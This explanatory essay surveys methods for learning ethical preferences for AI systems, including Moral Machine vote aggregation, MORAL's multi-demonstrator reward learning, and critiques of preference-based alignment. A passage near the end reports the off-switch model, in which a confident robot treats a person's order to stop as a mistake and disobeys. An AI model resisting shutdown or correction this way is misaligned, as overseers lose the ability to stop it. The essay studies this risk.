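*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) fits a separate model to each of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. Each model is a weighted sum of 23 features. For a new dilemma, each model can predict how its visitor would rank the options, and a voting rule can combine the rankings to pick one.

A car with failed brakes has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the researchers average everyone's weights in advance. The car then picks the option with the highest value under the average weights. The researchers prove that a wide class of voting rules would accept this option if applied to the rankings the averaged model generates. The rules only have to treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support.

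On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how much averaging distorts the vote, not how well the individual models represent the voters. Each visitor had made only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models produced the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84.3% of the time.

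Averaging can also create a preference that nobody holds. Suppose half the members of the invented group give a weight of 1 to each decade and 0 to each dependent, and the other half do the reverse. The average weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Xavier and Yasmin both score 1.5, and Zoe no longer affects the result. But the averaged model counts one decade as equal to one dependent, which no member does. If Xavier would gain 4 decades instead of 3, the model would choose him, while the members would remain evenly split. The high agreement on the Moral Machine data suggests that such clean splits are rare there.

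A vote among the separate models avoids this, but if one more person joined the half that ranks by decades, a majority vote would settle every conflict in that half's favour. Dependents would then matter only when patients tied on life gained. Some people would call that democratic, while others would want the minority to win some of the time, and the comparisons can't show which voting rule is fair.

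### Learning from demonstrators who disagree

Demonstrations can conflict too. One nurse may spend her spare minutes talking to patients while another tidies the ward. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn a separate reward function from each demonstrator and then ask a person to trade them off. The combined reward is a weighted sum with no negative weights, as in the value-system method, but with one term for each demonstrator instead of one for each value. A designer can add a handwritten reward for the main task as another term. The method works as follows:

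1. Learn each demonstrator's reward function with AIRL, and rescale it so that it doesn't dominate just because its numbers are larger.
2. Train a policy on the combined reward, using the current estimate of the weights.
3. From the policy's recent trajectories, choose a pair whose comparison would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible, and ask a person which trajectory is better.
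4. Update the weights with the Bradley-Terry model and return to step 2.

In the first test, an agent had 75 steps on a small grid to rescue six lost people and use a fire extinguisher. The researchers wrote a reward for using the extinguisher, but MORAL had to learn to rescue people by studying 50 demonstrations. It then received 25 comparisons that ranked rescues above firefighting. The final policy saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns a single reward function from comparisons, saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher, even with 1,000 comparisons. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the handwritten reward, so the result doesn't show that MORAL learns more from each comparison.

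The second test had a real conflict because the agent, which delivered packages on a larger grid, could also help people or clean dirty tiles but didn't have time to do everything. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided stepping on vases. The researchers repeated the training with different target ratios of delivering, helping and cleaning. After 25 comparisons each time, most policies came close to the target.

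Peschl and colleagues also tried to corrupt the agent by always preferring the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both learned reward functions penalised breaking them and no mixture with positive weights could reward it. The researchers present this as protection against malicious feedback, and note that it works only if every demonstrator behaves safely. The same property would also preserve a prejudice that the demonstrators shared. If both nurses neglected patients who didn't speak English, comparisons between mixtures of their habits couldn't teach the agent to do better.

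A program generated all the demonstrations and answers for MORAL. When it answered 10% of the questions at random, the policies matched their targets much less well, and people are unlikely to be as consistent as the program was. MORAL also relies on one person to make the final trade-off. If one reward function favors decades of life and another favors dependents, whoever compares Xavier with Yasmin decides between the two halves of the group. *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021), the thesis behind the method, separates the problem of translating human goals into a machine from the problem of choosing which values to put there, and MORAL mostly addresses the first.

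### Why a perfect prediction isn't enough

Suppose a hospital receptionist fills cancelled appointments by phoning people on the waiting list. She means to start with the sickest, but when she is tired, she phones whoever is easiest to talk to. She usually works from the top of an alphabetical list and skips names she finds hard to pronounce. A program that inferred rewards from her calls would learn rewards for easy conversations, early letters and easily pronounced names, because all of them help predict whom she phones, and more observations would only strengthen those inferences.

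Pooling many people's choices removes some of these faults. Noothigattu and colleagues quote Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who hope that individual moral mistakes will be "washed out in the aggregate". That is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but if a hundred receptionists skip the same names out of prejudice, the pooled data show that prejudice more clearly than any one person's record does.

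In Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano considers systems that observe a person, infer her preferences and act on them. The "easy" version of the problem assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. The system could then predict whom the receptionist would phone on any day, however tired she was, and so do her job exactly as well as she does. To do it better, it would need to know which of her choices were mistakes, and a perfect prediction of her choices doesn't include that. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about planners and rewards leads to the same conclusion. An extra assumption, such as that tiredness makes her choices worse, could separate some of her mistakes from her goals. That assumption wouldn't help with the names she skips, because she may skip them when fully rested and without regret.

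In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), the interviewer suggests that IRL could be a way of doing descriptive ethics, which records what people value without judging it. Hadfield-Menell, who worked with Stuart Russell on preference learning, usually thinks of IRL as a way to model behaviour, assuming that people pursue goals. On either view, IRL could accurately describe the receptionist's preference for familiar names without implying that anyone should act on it.

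### The case against building on preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong foundation for deciding how AI systems should behave. People form preferences for reasons. One person chooses Yasmin for a kidney because her children need her, and another because he thinks women deserve kidneys more than men. A reward function may assign the same number to both choices, and the number doesn't show whether the reason was a good one. Standard utility theory doesn't help, because it only requires preferences to be consistent, and bigoted preferences can be consistent.

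Preferences also change. If someone changes her mind because she learned a fact, a program can aim for what she would want if she were well informed. But people's preferences also adapt to bad conditions. A patient whom hospitals have turned away for years may stop wanting treatment, and that preference is no better informed than her earlier one. A system that aims to satisfy people's current preferences might succeed by changing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if we judge systems only by whether they satisfy expressed preferences, we can't distinguish systems that respect people's agency from those that shape what people want.

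Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about prejudiced majorities when a system learns from many people. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system trained on their equally weighted answers will probably repeat it. They suggest giving more weight to the people most at risk of harm, who also tend to know more about that harm, or sometimes giving an affected group a veto.

They mainly propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant would respect a user's values but refuse to help the user hurt someone. They still accept learned rewards for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people willingly trade time against comfort and face no sharp moral dilemma. By that test, IRL suits a route planner much better than a kidney programme.

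However, the standards for a role also have to come from people, whose judgments may reflect the same prejudices. The proposal mainly changes the question people are asked. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but they might answer differently if asked whether a chatbot should do so, all things considered. A kidney survey could also ask which patient a fair hospital would choose, rather than which the respondent would choose. Experts in the value-system experiments already answer this kind of question when they judge which trajectory is more professional, regardless of which they prefer. Their answers are evidence about a standard, although they can't show that the standard is right.

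### Better judgments and better judges

One reply is to learn from what people think after careful reflection instead of from what they do. In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano suggests that an outcome is valuable to the extent that a person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. This excludes many of the receptionist's faults. For example, she would probably not endorse phoning the easiest patients first if she had a quiet hour to think about the waiting list.

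But nobody deliberates extensively about every case, so a program would have to predict the result, with few completed deliberations to check its predictions against. The result may also depend on who advises the person and which cases she considers first. Since people's answers to the same dilemma can change from day to day, it's also hard to tell when she has finished deliberating. The two halves of the invented group might deliberate for a year and still disagree. A short tree could help by showing someone the rule her past answers imply. She may find she has been ignoring dependents whenever a patient drinks, and decide she disagrees with that, though the tree wouldn't show whether her second opinion is better than her first.

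Another reply is to choose the judges more carefully. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that Moral Machine visitors may be poorly informed or not think for long. In a related project, some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and models of their preferences predicted about 90% of their choices.

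These people understood the work and had to live with the results, which is a good reason to trust their answers more than those of casual website visitors. But somebody had to decide to include volunteers and leave out, for example, local taxpayers. Experts can also share a professional blind spot. Readable trees would let outsiders see what the chosen judges care about, but not who should have been chosen.

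### Evidence that people can correct

A hospital could also use the learned preferences as evidence and leave the decision to people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this view, describing collected preferences as information about what we care about. Noothigattu and colleagues limit the role of their voting system too. A self-driving car uses the system only when the dilemma is unavoidable and the law doesn't settle it, and the researchers hope to add ethical principles that would take priority over the vote.

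In the interview, Hadfield-Menell explains why it is risky for a machine to treat its estimate as final. In a simple mathematical model, a robot that is unsure of its goal always lets a person switch it off if it believes the person is perfectly rational. This guarantee fails if the robot thinks that people sometimes make mistakes. The more confident it becomes about what someone wants, the more reason it has to treat an order to stop as a mistake. If its model leaves out things the person cares about, it becomes overconfident and disobeys more often than it should. A reward function learned from a short list of features is likely to leave such things out.

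Correction is where a readable tree helps most. Suppose a program learns this rule from a transplant committee's past choices:

- If one patient would gain at least a decade more than the other, choose that patient.
- Otherwise, choose the patient who lives closer to the hospital.

Some members defend the second test because a patient who lives nearby can get to surgery quickly. Others point out that the distant districts are poorer. The tree doesn't show which of these explains the committee's choices, but it shows the members what to argue about. They can replace distance with time on the waiting list, run the new tree on old cases and see which patients would have received a different decision. A list of weights would reveal an unwanted feature too, and the committee could set its weight to zero. But a tree also shows when the feature matters, which in this case is only when the patients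 would gain similar amounts of life.

If the committee deletes the distance test and has the program grow a new tree from the same choices, the program may split on type of insurance instead, because insurance type separates many of the same patients. The committee has to check what the new test is a proxy for, or write that part of the tree itself.

The corrected tree will usually match the old choices less well. If the original matched 90% of them and the new one matches 82%, the drop may only mean that the committee has stopped doing something it now rejects. Predictive accuracy can't show whether the new rule is an improvement, so the members have to judge it by their reasons and by its effects on patients. Reading the trees can't settle a disagreement about what matters, either. The two halves of the invented group would each get a tree with a single test, one on decades and one on dependents.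 Both trees would be perfectly clear and accurate, but the hospital would still have to choose between Xavier and Yasmin.
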